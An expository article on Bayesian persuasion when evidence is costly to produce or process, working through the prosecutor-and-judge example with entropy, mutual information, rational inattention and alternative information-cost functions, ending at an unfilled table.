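# Bayesian persuasion when information is costly to produce or to process

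## The persuasion problem and what it means for information to cost something

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics and game theory of how one party, the sender, can influence the decision of another, the receiver, by choosing what evidence the receiver will see. The sender cannot lie, pay or threaten. He chooses a test, study or investigation, and the receiver sees its unaltered result, revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then does whatever is best for her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) set out the general model, with methods close to those that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used for repeated games. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the examples of a school that may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades and a map service that can reduce congestion by giving drivers noisy traffic reports.

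In the 2011 model, evidence is free. The sender can commission any study he can describe, and the receiver absorbs the result without effort. Usually neither is true, since a clinical trial costs money to run and a long report can take an afternoon to read. Costly persuasion is the study of what happens when the model includes such costs for the sender or the receiver. The free case comes first because every costly version modifies it.

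### The model with free evidence

Neither the sender nor the receiver knows the state of the world, and both start with the same belief about it, the prior. The sender chooses a signal, which here means a rule that gives the probability of each possible result in each state. A signal therefore corresponds to the whole design of a test rather than to one reading from it. The receiver sees both the chosen signal and its result, forms a new belief, the posterior, and acts. Her action affects both parties, whose interests may differ. When two actions are equally good for her, Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she takes the one the sender prefers.

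In their running example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The prior probability that the defendant is guilty is 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, and the law requires him to report all the results.

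If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If he commissions an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. His best investigation doubles that conviction rate. It has two possible results, g (which points to guilt) and i (which points to innocence). A guilty defendant always produces g, while an innocent one produces g with probability 3/7 and i with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get result g, and 40 innocent people get result i. When the judge sees g, she calculates that the probability of guilt is 30/60 = 0.5 and convicts. When she sees i, she is certain of innocence and acquits. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

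The judge's posteriors are correct, and she decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100 (the 40 acquittals and half of the 60 convictions). But she would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. The investigation is therefore worth nothing to her, and if reading the file had even a small cost, she would acquit without reading it.

### Why the posteriors must average to the prior

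The only thing the prosecutor cannot do is raise, on average, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty. The probability of seeing g times the posterior after g equals the probability that the defendant is guilty and g occurs. The same holds for i, so the two products add up to the probability of guilt, which in the example is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. However an investigation sorts 100 defendants into piles, the piles together still contain 30 guilty people.

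Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is also the only limit. Every distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior has a signal that produces it. In that signal, the probability of a result in a given state is the posterior probability of the state after that result, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the state's prior probability. For an innocent defendant and result g, that is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, the number above.

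The sender can therefore choose posteriors directly instead of searching over all possible investigations, and the problem can be drawn as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the judge's posterior, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 below a posterior of 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. A signal with two possible results corresponds to two points on this graph, and its average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at the prior, 0.3. Full revelation joins the points at beliefs 0 and 1, which gives an average payoff of 0.3. An investigation with posteriors 0.1 and 0.5 gives 0.5. Joining the points at beliefs 0 and 0.5 gives 0.6, the highest average payoff possible.

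If one does this for every prior, the best heights form the smallest concave function that never falls below the payoff graph. Constructing this function is called concavification. In the example, it equals twice the prior up to 0.5 and 1 after that, so the prosecutor gains from persuasion whenever the judge would otherwise acquit. The points where the line touches the payoff graph are the posteriors to aim for, and the recipe above turns them into a signal.

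If the graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief is concave, he does best to reveal nothing, and if it is convex, he does best to reveal everything. Two features of the prosecutor's solution also carry over to other problems. First, when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right, because the sender could have used any remaining doubt to make an action he prefers more likely. In the prosecutor's case, this means the judge never acquits a guilty defendant. Second, when the receiver is left uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions, except in some knife-edge cases. If the prosecutor made the judge more certain of guilt than a conviction requires, he would reduce the chance of getting one.

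### Commitment

All of this depends on the sender's commitment to fix the signal in advance and neither alter nor hide its result. In most older models of strategic communication, the sender has less power. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, he already knows the truth and can say anything at no cost, so the receiver has to work out how far to believe him. With commitment, she faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty.

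The assumption that the sender can commit is a strong one, and Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it partly by pointing to institutions. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Brady v. Maryland*, an American prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. The major biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if its investigators registered it before enrolling anyone. A school that adopts a coarse grading scale commits to it for every student. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the assumption can be relaxed. If the prosecutor sees the result in private and can withhold some of it, the possible outcomes of the game stay the same, provided that whatever he sends is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. Even when the sender cannot commit at all, the model gives an upper bound on what he could gain from any form of communication.

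In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris favour an interpretation in which commitment matters less. An analyst who does not know what the players in a game have learned can use the design problem to work out how they might behave under many different arrangements of information, and no actual designer needs to exist.

The example's assumption that the prosecutor controls the evidence seems harder to defend. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that if an unexpected witness came forward, the prosecutor would have to report the testimony even though it would spoil his design. A judge who can make her own inquiries poses the same threat more systematically.

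### Measuring how much a signal reveals

Defining a cost of information first requires a way to compare how much information two signals contain. The most cautious comparison uses garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if somebody could produce it from the other's results by adding noise or ignoring a part. The prosecutor's best investigation is a garbling of the fully revealing one, because he could produce it by running the conclusive test, reporting every finding of guilt as g, and relabeling each finding of innocence as g with probability 3/7. No decision-maker, whatever her aims, can do better with the garbled signal than with the original. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if the state is taken to be the result of the most informative test available to the sender, his whole problem is to choose how much to garble that result.

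Garbling leaves many pairs of signals unranked and gives no quantities. To quantify information, most of the literature uses entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of the uncertainty in a belief. Entropy is the sum of each state's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. It is 0 when the belief is certain, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A fair coin has entropy −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or one bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The prior on the defendant has entropy −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7) ≈ 0.611 nats, which is slightly lower because the judge already leans one way.

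Mutual information is the average fall in entropy from a signal. Looking at the coin removes all 0.693 nats. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge with no uncertainty 40% of the time and with 0.693 nats, the same as for a coin flip, 60% of the time, so its mutual information with the defendant's guilt is 0.611 − 0.6 × 0.693 ≈ 0.195. Mutual information is never negative, although a single result can leave the receiver more uncertain than before, as result g does by moving the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5. Average entropy cannot rise because entropy is a concave function of belief, which is why Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013), in *Costly Persuasion*, take concavity as the defining property of any measure of uncertainty.

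Relative entropy, written D(q‖p), measures how far belief q is from belief p. It is the average of ln(q/p) over the states, weighted by the probabilities in q. Moving the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5 gives a relative entropy of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087, and moving it from 0.3 to certainty of innocence gives ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.357. Relative entropy is not an ordinary distance, because moving back from 0.5 to 0.3 gives 0.082 instead of 0.087. *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* (Dean, 2022) shows algebraically that mutual information equals the average relative entropy of the posteriors from the prior. Here that average is 0.6 × 0.087 + 0.4 × 0.357 ≈ 0.195, as before.

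| Investigation | Posteriors | Convictions | Judge is right | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Fully revealing | 0 and 1 | 30% | 100% | 0.611 |
| Prosecutor's best | 0 and 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 0.195 |
| Weaker alternative | 0.1 and 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.102 |

The last two rows are equally useful to the judge, even though one contains almost twice as much information as the other. Nats measure how much a belief moves on average, not whether the movement helps anyone decide.

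### Attention as the scarce resource

The idea that the reader bears a cost is older than any of these models. In a lecture published as *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), Herbert Simon observed that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information consumes the attention of its recipients and somebody has to allocate that attention. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he also claimed that recipients bear most of the cost of information in such a world. He suggested that his friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. He reported that the total alarmed them but that they kept their subscriptions.

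Christopher Sims, a macroeconomist, gave the idea a mathematical form to explain why people respond so slowly and erratically to news that anyone can read. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that a person's actions can depend on what she observes only through a communication channel of finite capacity, in Shannon's sense. A channel consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, and the probability of each output given each input, so it is the same mathematical object as a signal. On this account, a rationally inattentive person designs a signal for herself. All the information is available, she can learn about any part of it in any form, and she picks the form that serves her decision best for the attention it uses. Sims set a fixed ceiling on mutual information, whereas many later models let her take in as much as she likes but subtract λ from her payoff for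 each nat.

Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, give an argument from coding theory for measuring reading time in nats. If information arrives in the most efficient code, the number of symbols a person has to take in is proportional, on average, to mutual information, and so is the effort if each symbol takes about the same effort. This argument applies to processing information that is already available, not to producing new evidence. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, made the same distinction. A clinical trial, a focus group on packaging and a step outside to check for rain each yield one bit if the odds were even beforehand, but he thought it unhelpful to treat the three as equal draws on a limited capacity. In the persuasion problem, entropy is therefore easier to justify as a measure of the judge's reading effort than of the prosecutor's spending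 on laboratory tests.

### Mistakes on purpose

A receiver who finds attention costly will choose to be wrong some of the time. Suppose a person has to say how a fair coin landed and wins 1 if she is right. She can find the answer by reading a tedious text, but attention costs her λ = 0.5 per nat. If she reads nothing, her expected payoff is 0.5. If she reads until she is certain, she wins for sure but spends 0.5 × 0.693 on attention, which leaves about 0.653. She does better by stopping earlier. Each additional percentage point of accuracy adds 0.01 to her expected winnings but costs more than the one before. Going from 60% to 61% costs about 0.002, while going from 98% to 99% costs about 0.021. Her net payoff is highest, at about 0.717, when her accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−1/λ)), here 88%, so she chooses to read only enough to be wrong 12% of the time.

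Under an entropy cost, the inattentive judge never finds it worthwhile to become completely certain, however small λ is, because the slope of entropy becomes infinite as a belief approaches 0 or 1. The judge in the 2011 model, by contrast, became certain of innocence in 40% of cases at no cost to herself.

The receiver also chooses which mistakes she is more likely to make. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe an employer who must accept or reject a job applicant of unknown quality. He needs to learn only whether the applicant is better than the alternative, and it is worth learning this more reliably when more is at stake. He therefore seldom rejects an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, but often errs on those who are about as good as the alternative. If he is sure enough either way at the start, he does not look at the application at all. His decisions follow the applicant's true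 quality more closely when the stakes are higher or information is easier to process. His errors depend on what he stands to lose, though they may look like carelessness to an observer. A sender who knows this has to plan for a receiver who may garble his evidence further, ignore it, or look for her own.

### What a price does to the picture

Concavification worked for the prosecutor because his payoff depended only on the judge's posterior. Any investigation that brought her to 0.5 got him a conviction, so the graph had a height of 1 there. The last two rows of the table both contain the posterior 0.5, and the judge convicts at 0.5 in both. But if the prosecutor has to pay for the investigation by the nat, one costs him nearly twice as much as the other. His payoff after a conviction is then 1 minus the cost of the investigation he ran, and that cost depends on what the investigation would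 have shown had it gone the other way. This is the obstacle Gentzkow and Kamenica identify. Once signals have a cost, the sender's payoff at a given posterior may depend on the signal that led there. The payoff at 0.5 then has no single height to plot, so there is no graph over which to draw the concave function.

The formula for relative entropy suggests a way around this problem. The cost of 0.195 nats was a probability-weighted average of two terms, 0.357 for the posterior 0 and 0.087 for the posterior 0.5. The weaker alternative has a different term for its low posterior but the same 0.087 for 0.5. If the prosecutor subtracts only that term from the payoff of a conviction, instead of the whole cost, the graph has a single height at 0.5. This doesn't work for every way of charging for evidence. A flat fee for opening an investigation of any size, for example, cannot be split into terms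 that stay the same from one signal to the next.

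## Deciding who pays and choosing a cost function

A flat fee is one of many possible cost functions for evidence. Before comparing them, a modeller has to decide who bears the cost, because a function that suits a judge reading a file may not suit the laboratory that produced it.

### Who pays, and for what

Four arrangements recur in models of costly persuasion, and each has real examples. In *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, Jiang (2024) describes a pharmaceutical company that pays for a clinical trial to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration to approve a drug, and an entrepreneur who builds a prototype to convince an investor. Receivers like this investor often pay for evidence of their own, by hiring outside experts or commissioning technical due diligence. In *Experimental Cost of Information*, Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2021) describe a buyer who has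 to spend time and effort to understand a long contract with many clauses and add-ons. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* lists calorie information for Starbucks customers among attempts to nudge consumers, but this information works only if the customer looks at it.

| Who pays, and for what | Order of events | What the receiver can learn | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
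| The sender, to produce evidence | The sender chooses and pays for a signal; the receiver sees the result free and acts | Everything in the sender's signal | Clinical trial for a regulator |
| The receiver, to gather her own evidence | The receiver sees the sender's result free, then chooses and pays for a further signal, then acts | More than the sender's signal contains | Investor's due diligence |
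| The receiver, to process the sender's evidence | The sender fixes a signal; the receiver chooses how closely to read it, pays and acts | At most what the sender's signal contains | Buyer reading a contract |
| The receiver, to look at all | The sender fixes a signal; the receiver's effort sets the chance that she sees the result; she acts | All of the sender's signal or none of it | Calorie counts in a coffee shop |

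The cost directly reduces the sender's payoff only if he pays it. If the receiver pays, the sender still has to predict how the cost will change what she learns and does.

Gathering information can be hard to tell apart from processing it. Denti and colleagues count both reading the contract and hiring a consultant as ways for the buyer to inform herself. A consultant who explains the clauses helps her process what the seller wrote, while one who inspects the goods gathers evidence that the seller didn't supply. The difference matters to a persuader. If the judge can only read the prosecutor's file, she ends up with the file or a garbling of it, and he can keep a fact from her by not investigating it. If she can hire her own investigator, she can discover that fact at a cost.

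The timing of the free information also matters. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* concludes that the promise of free information later encourages people to buy more information now. In the second row of the table, the free evidence comes first, so the receiver has already updated her belief on it when she decides what to buy. *Selling Data to an Agent with Endogenous Information* (2021), which is about selling data rather than persuasion, includes an agent of this kind, who can run one experiment after another, starting each from her current belief. Her cost can be either the fall in a measure of uncertainty or a fixed fee each time she runs a given experiment.

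In the last row, *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) defines the receiver's effort as the probability that she updates her beliefs at all. She doesn't choose which parts of the evidence to take in. The sender then has to persuade her to look at the evidence as well as to act.

### Costs that measure a fall in uncertainty

Mutual information is the average fall in entropy, and replacing entropy with another measure of uncertainty gives other cost functions. For any concave function H of the belief, the cost of a signal is H at the prior minus the average of H over the posteriors, multiplied by a constant, which is k if the sender bears the cost and λ if the receiver does. The cost is posterior-separable even if H changes with the prior, and uniformly posterior-separable if H is the same at every prior. *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*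 (2025) calls mutual information the quintessential uniform case.

Gentzkow and Kamenica suggest residual variance as an alternative to entropy. It is the sum of p(1 − p) over the states, where p is the probability of each state. For a defendant who is either guilty or innocent, it equals 2p(1 − p), which is 0.42 at the prior of 0.3. The prosecutor's best investigation moves the probability of guilt to 0 in 40% of cases and to 0.5 in the other 60%. The residual variance is then 0 or 0.5, with an average of 0.3, so the investigation costs 0.42 − 0.3 = 0.12. Under entropy, the same investigation cost 0.195 nats.

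These two numbers are in different units, but each can be compared with the cost of the weaker alternative, whose posteriors are 0.1 and 0.5. That alternative costs 0.08 under residual variance and 0.102 under entropy, so the prosecutor's best investigation is 50% more expensive under residual variance and 92% more expensive under entropy. The increase is larger under entropy because the best investigation sometimes proves innocence, and the slope of entropy, unlike that of residual variance, grows without bound near certainty. A receiver whose cost is residual variance may choose to become certain. The person guessing the coin, who stopped at 88% accuracy when attention cost her 0.5 per nat, would read until she was sure if it cost her 0.5 per unit of residual variance.

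Adding a linear function of the belief to H doesn't change the cost, because the posteriors average to the prior and the added terms cancel. Gentzkow and Kamenica therefore set H to 0 at every belief that assigns probability 1 to one state. Entropy and residual variance already equal 0 at those beliefs.

One convenient property of uniformly posterior-separable costs is that the expected cost of learning something does not depend on how many steps it takes. Suppose a judge pays for the prosecutor's best investigation and then, in the 60% of cases where it leaves her belief in guilt at 0.5, pays to learn the truth. Under entropy cost, her expected cost is 0.195 + 0.6 × 0.693 = 0.611 nats, the same as the cost of learning the truth in one step.

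The other property, which Dean calls locally invariant posteriors, is that the best posteriors stay the same when the prior changes. If a receiver with a prior of 0.5 should learn until her belief is either 0.2 or 0.8, she should aim for the same two beliefs from any prior between them. With a prior of 0.3, she reaches 0.8 with probability 1/6 instead of 1/2.

In *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, Denti (2022) calls posterior separability "nearly universal" in work on rational inattention and gives conditions for testing it against people's choices. He also identifies situations in which the assumption is not compelling.

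### When the cost should not depend on the prior

The mutual information in a signal depends on what its reader already believes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time in either of two states. Its result carries 0.193 nats for someone who thinks the states equally likely, but only 0.008 nats for someone who is already 99% sure of one. This dependence on the prior is reasonable if the cost represents attention, because the second person learns little from the result and an efficient code uses short messages for what its reader expects. But a drug trial of the same accuracy needs the same number of patients and nurses whatever anyone believed beforehand. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) therefore recommends a cost that is independent of the prior when a market sets the price of information or when the cost is that of physically producing it.

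Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that the prior can affect which of two signals costs more. Suppose one search finds proof of guilt for half of the guilty defendants and nothing for anyone else, and another finds proof of innocence for half of the innocent and nothing for anyone else. If 30% of defendants are guilty, the search for guilt costs 0.215 nats and the search for innocence 0.162. If 70% are guilty, the two costs swap, whereas a laboratory's prices for tests would not depend on the share of defendants who are guilty.

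Denti and colleagues prove a more general version of the objection. They show that the entropy cost of moving beliefs cannot be derived from a fixed cost for each experiment, because the entropy cost of any experiment shrinks towards zero as the prior approaches certainty, while a fixed cost would not. The same is true of every uniformly posterior-separable cost whose H is bounded.

They illustrate the problem with a bargaining game by Doron Ravid. A seller offers a good in a complicated contract, and the buyer incurs an entropy cost to learn the price. If she is certain that the seller will charge a particular price, she has no uncertainty to remove, so every way of checking the contract costs her nothing. She can then plan to accept that price and refuse any other, which gives the seller a reason to charge exactly what she expects. Any price up to the value of the good can therefore be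 an equilibrium. If each experiment instead has a fixed cost, the buyer's expectations no longer affect her cost of checking, and the game gives much sharper predictions.

A similar problem can arise in persuasion when the receiver gathers her own evidence. The sender chooses the belief the receiver starts from, so under an entropy cost he also changes the cost of each of her inquiries.

A reference belief fixes this. The modeller chooses one belief and bases the signal's cost on how much the signal would reduce, on average, the uncertainty of someone who held it, whatever the actual prior is. Gentzkow and Kamenica define the sender's cost this way, and Denti and colleagues call the result the experimental version of a cost. Suppose the reference belief is 0.5. If half of all defendants were guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation would give result g with probability 5/7, leaving a 0.7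 probability of guilt, and would otherwise prove innocence. Its cost is therefore 0.693 − (5/7) × 0.611 = 0.257 nats, and would be the same if only 3% of defendants were guilty.

One can convert a posterior from one prior to a reference prior without knowing which signal produced it, by multiplying its odds by the reference odds and dividing by the prior odds. For example, if the prior is 0.3 and the reference prior is 0.5, a posterior of 0.5 has converted odds of 1 × 1 ÷ (3/7) = 7/3, which is a belief of 0.7. Each posterior can therefore still be assigned its own part of the cost, as concavification requires.

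However, some production costs do depend on beliefs. In Jiang's drug trial, the company has to pay to treat a patient with existing drugs if she does not recover, so a company that expects few failures expects the same trial to cost less. Jiang derives the expected cost from a model in which the sender draws one piece of news at a time and good and bad news have different costs. He evaluates it at the sender's belief rather than the receiver's, which matters because the sender starts with private information and the two beliefs differ. Denti and colleagues agree that a cost may depend on the prior if the experimenter can run several experiments in sequence, but they show that even then the cost cannot keep falling as the prior becomes more certain.

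### Repeated evidence and the price of certainty

A reference belief changes the starting point of the measurement but not the measure of uncertainty. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, object to entropy because it assigns too low a cost to large amounts of evidence. In their example, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. Both are equally likely, and somebody flips the coin to find out which is true. Under entropy, the first flip costs about 0.19 nats. The second adds only 0.13, since it often repeats what the first showed. Even an infinite number of flips costs just 0.69, or 3.6 times as much as one. For somebody who pays the same amount for each flip, the total cost would instead grow in proportion to the number of flips.

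Their own cost function follows from four assumptions. Signals with the same informational content cost the same. Two independent signals cost the sum of their separate costs. A signal that arrives only half the time, with nothing learned otherwise, costs half as much. The fourth assumption is a technical form of continuity. They prove that the cost must then be

C = Σ β(i, j) × D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different states and Pᵢ is the distribution of results in state i. The relative entropy D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ) is the average strength of the evidence for i over j when i is true, measured as a log-likelihood ratio, so economists call this a log-likelihood-ratio cost. The coefficient β(i, j) sets the price of such evidence. No prior appears in the formula.

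Under this cost, ten flips cost ten times as much as one, and any signal that can rule out a state has infinite cost, so Pomatto and colleagues exclude such signals. The prosecutor therefore cannot run his best investigation, because result i proves innocence, but he can run the weaker alternative, which costs 1.05 if both coefficients are 1.

The coefficients don't have to be symmetric. Pomatto and colleagues note that proving guilt can require quite different evidence from proving innocence, and a modeller can give β(guilty, innocent) and β(innocent, guilty) different values. Under mutual information with equally likely states, swapping the states in a signal never changes its cost.

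Constant marginal cost is natural for a company that phones customers, since the hundredth call costs as much as the first. It is less natural when much of the cost is fixed, as Pomatto and colleagues say. *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2021) deals with perception, where constant marginal cost is also doubtful. Each further gain in precision in telling two similar things apart may be harder than the last, so marginal cost may rise. The log-likelihood-ratio cost therefore fits the prosecutor's spending on tests better than it fits the judge's reading.

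### States that resemble each other

Under mutual information only the probabilities of the states matter, so distinguishing 51 blue dots from 49 is as easy as distinguishing 99 from 1. Pomatto and colleagues show that this can be odd when information has to be produced. Suppose GDP per person is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 20,000 to 80,000. Under mutual information, finding out whether it is above 50,000 costs the same as finding out, with the same accuracy, whether it is even. If β(i, j) is instead proportional to 1/(i − j)², so that closer values are harder to tell apart, finding out whether it is even costs about 6,700 times as much. They add that mutual information is right for somebody who reads the figure in a newspaper, because the last digit is as easy to read as the first.

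Hébert and Woodford account for similarity between states while staying within the uniformly posterior-separable class. They group states into overlapping neighbourhoods, such as pairs of adjacent values. The cost of a signal is the sum of the costs of telling states apart within each neighbourhood, weighted in proportion to the neighbourhood's probability. Because this cost is still an expected fall in one fixed H, the methods for entropy still apply.

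None of this affects the basic courtroom example, because two states form only one pair. It would matter if the judge had to choose a sentence and the state were the seriousness of the offence.

The choice of cost function can also change an economic model's conclusions. Hébert and Woodford consider a seller offering a security to a buyer who can acquire costly information about the assets behind it. If the buyer's cost is mutual information, debt is the best security for the seller. If learning about good states costs more than learning about bad ones, the best security looks more like equity. They warn that a modeller could make almost any security optimal by choosing suitable weights in the cost function.

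### Accuracy and rewards

Entropy also fixes how accuracy responds to rewards. In the coin example, a person who is right 88% of the time for a prize of 1 must be right 98% of the time for a prize of 2, because the first accuracy rate determines λ, the only free parameter. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto note in *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) that people in perceptual experiments often respond less to rewards than entropy implies.

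Replacing Shannon entropy with a more general measure of uncertainty makes the cost function more flexible. Dean mentions the Tsallis entropies as alternatives. They have the form (1 − Σ pᑫ)/(q − 1), which gives residual variance when q = 2 and approaches Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. But residual variance makes the problem worse, because a person who is 88% accurate for a prize of 1 would be certain for a prize of 2. For accuracy to respond more slowly to the prize, the cost must rise more steeply near certainty than a cost based on Shannon entropy does.

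In a 2022 paper that Dean's lecture summarises, Caplin, Dean and Leahy identified what a modeller gives up by using a cost other than entropy. They characterise each class of cost functions by the choices it produces. The uniformly posterior-separable class is characterised by a property called locally invariant posteriors, and within that class only entropy also satisfies invariance under compression. Suppose the judge's file distinguishes left-handed innocent defendants from right-handed ones. Under entropy, she convicts both groups equally often. With other costs, splitting a state in a way that is irrelevant to her decision can change how well she decides.

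Bloedel and colleagues propose a class of costs, called f-information, that includes all posterior-separable costs and others besides. It is built from f-divergences, which are general measures of how far apart distributions are. Each state produces its own distribution of results, and the cost measures how far these distributions are from a single compromise distribution, chosen to be as close to all of them as possible. Bloedel and colleagues compare the compromise to a mean and the cost to a variance. For mutual information, which is one case, the compromise is the overall frequency of each result.

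The costs they call Csiszár information, after the information theorist Imre Csiszár, are mostly not posterior-separable. The modeller picks a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 and, in each state, applies it to the ratio of a result's probability to its compromise probability. The cost is the average of these values for the best compromise. With φ(t) = ½(t − 1)², the prosecutor's best investigation has a cost of 0.142, and the compromise gives result g a probability of 0.578, although g occurs 60% of the time. Since the compromise depends on the whole investigation, changing how the investigation treats the innocent can change the cost of a result that points to guilt. The posterior 0.5 therefore has no fixed cost, and ordinary concavification fails.

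In return, the modeller can choose how strongly accuracy responds to rewards and still use formulas almost as simple as those for entropy. *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs* (Ui, 2026) reduces the choice to one parameter, with mutual information as a special case. Observed choices can also help distinguish Csiszár costs from posterior-separable ones. Under a posterior-separable cost, a receiver never needs to use more actions than there are states. Bloedel and colleagues show that, with at least three states, smooth Csiszár costs other than mutual information sometimes make her strictly prefer to use more actions than states.

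The table gives the cost of three investigations at a prior of 0.3. The units differ between rows, so only costs in the same row are comparable.

| Cost function | Weaker alternative (0.1 and 0.5) | Prosecutor's best (0 and 0.5) | Fully revealing (0 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, from the prior | 0.102 | 0.195 | 0.611 |
| Entropy, from a reference belief of 0.5 | 0.124 | 0.257 | 0.693 |
| Residual variance, from the prior | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.420 |
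| Residual variance, from a reference belief of 0.5 | 0.118 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Log-likelihood ratio, both coefficients 1 | 1.046 | infinite | infinite |
| Csiszár, φ(t) = ½(t − 1)² | 0.095 | 0.142 | 0.458 |

### Adding up accuracy rates

Gentzkow and Kamenica give a simpler example of a plausible cost outside their tractable class. A test has one accuracy rate for the guilty and another for the innocent, and its cost is the sum of the two rates. The prosecutor's best investigation identifies all the guilty and 4/7 of the innocent, so it costs about 1.57. They state that no combination of uncertainty measure and reference belief can reproduce this cost function.

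The obstacle is small. A useless test that always reports guilt is right about all of the guilty and none of the innocent, so it costs 1, whereas all cost functions in their class assign zero cost to a useless test. If one subtracts 1 from the sum, and labels the results so that the sum is never below 1, the cost does fit the class. The reference belief is 0.5, and H is 1 − |2p − 1|, a tent-shaped function that peaks at 0.5. The remaining fixed cost of 1 doesn't affect which test the prosecutor chooses if he must run one, but it matters if he can avoid it by running none. Csiszár costs are a stronger example of the difficulty, because they assign zero cost to useless evidence and still are not a sum of separate terms for each posterior.

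### A price or a fixed capacity

So far each unit of information has had a cost, but under Sims's fixed capacity, attention is free up to a limit. The two approaches can give the same answer for a single decision. At a cost of 0.5 per nat, the person learning about the coin takes in 0.328 nats and is right 88% of the time. Someone with a fixed capacity of 0.328 nats would be right equally often.

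If the prize doubles, the person who pays a price reads more and reaches 98% accuracy, while the person with a fixed capacity stays at 88% because they were already using all of it. If a second coin arrives with its own prize, the first person treats it as a separate problem, but the second has to take attention away from the first coin. A price is therefore the better model for a reader who can work longer or hire help, and a fixed capacity is better for one who has only an hour before a hearing.

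A price per nat and a capacity limit also lead to different outcomes when the evidence is worthless to the judge. At any positive price, she leaves the prosecutor's best investigation unread and acquits everyone. With at least 0.195 nats of spare capacity, she loses nothing by reading it and can convict 60% of defendants. The same distinction applies to a sender's spending, since a prosecutor with a fixed annual budget behaves differently from one who can buy more laboratory time whenever a conviction justifies it.

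The coding argument for measuring capacity by mutual information relies on a theorem, which Dean cites, that holds exactly only in the limit of a long series of similar decisions, when the reader can encode many cases together. A judge who reads one file at a time cannot do this, so for her a capacity in nats is only an approximation.

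## Finding the best signal when the sender pays for evidence

A sender who pays for evidence can still find his best signal on a graph, provided that the cost is an expected fall in uncertainty. Gentzkow and Kamenica adapt the method for free evidence by charging for each posterior separately. If the modeller measures uncertainty from the prior, the steps are these:

1. For each posterior, work out what the receiver would do and what that is worth to the sender.
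2. Subtract k times the fall in uncertainty, H(prior) − H(posterior).
3. Concavify the adjusted graph. The height of the resulting concave function at the prior is the sender's best payoff after costs.
4. Read off the best posteriors and turn them into a signal, as with free evidence.

The charge in step 2 is negative for any posterior more uncertain than the prior. A posterior of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693, against 0.611 at the judge's prior of 0.3, so it earns the prosecutor a credit of 0.082k. He cannot gain overall, because the charges at his other posteriors always at least cancel the credit. The relative-entropy terms from the first section, 0.087 for the posterior 0.5 and 0.357 for the posterior 0, would work equally well, because they give different heights at single posteriors but the same total for every investigation.

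The sender gains from persuasion if the concave function lies above the adjusted graph at the prior. If the two coincide there, he should buy no evidence.

### The prosecutor pays by the nat

Below 0.5, where the judge acquits, the prosecutor's adjusted graph is the entropy curve scaled by k and shifted down. The graph jumps up by 1 at 0.5, then falls. The prosecutor still wants the judge's belief to be exactly 0.5 when she convicts, now also because a stronger case would cost more. Only the lower posterior changes. It was 0 when evidence was free, but with an entropy cost the prosecutor never makes the judge certain of innocence, so it is now above 0.

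The best lower posterior, p, is the point where a straight line from the top of the jump just touches the curve. The curve's slope at p is k ln((1 − p)/p). A line with that slope through the curve at p reaches, at a belief of 0.5, a height of −(k/2) ln(p(1 − p)), leaving out a constant that applies everywhere. The top of the jump is at k ln 2 + 1. Setting the two equal gives

p(1 − p) = e^(−2/k) / 4.

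At k = 2, the lower posterior p is 0.102. The posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so the judge's posterior is 0.5 with probability (0.3 − 0.102)/(0.5 − 0.102), or 49.7%.

| Price k | Lower posterior | Convictions | Nats bought | Spending | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
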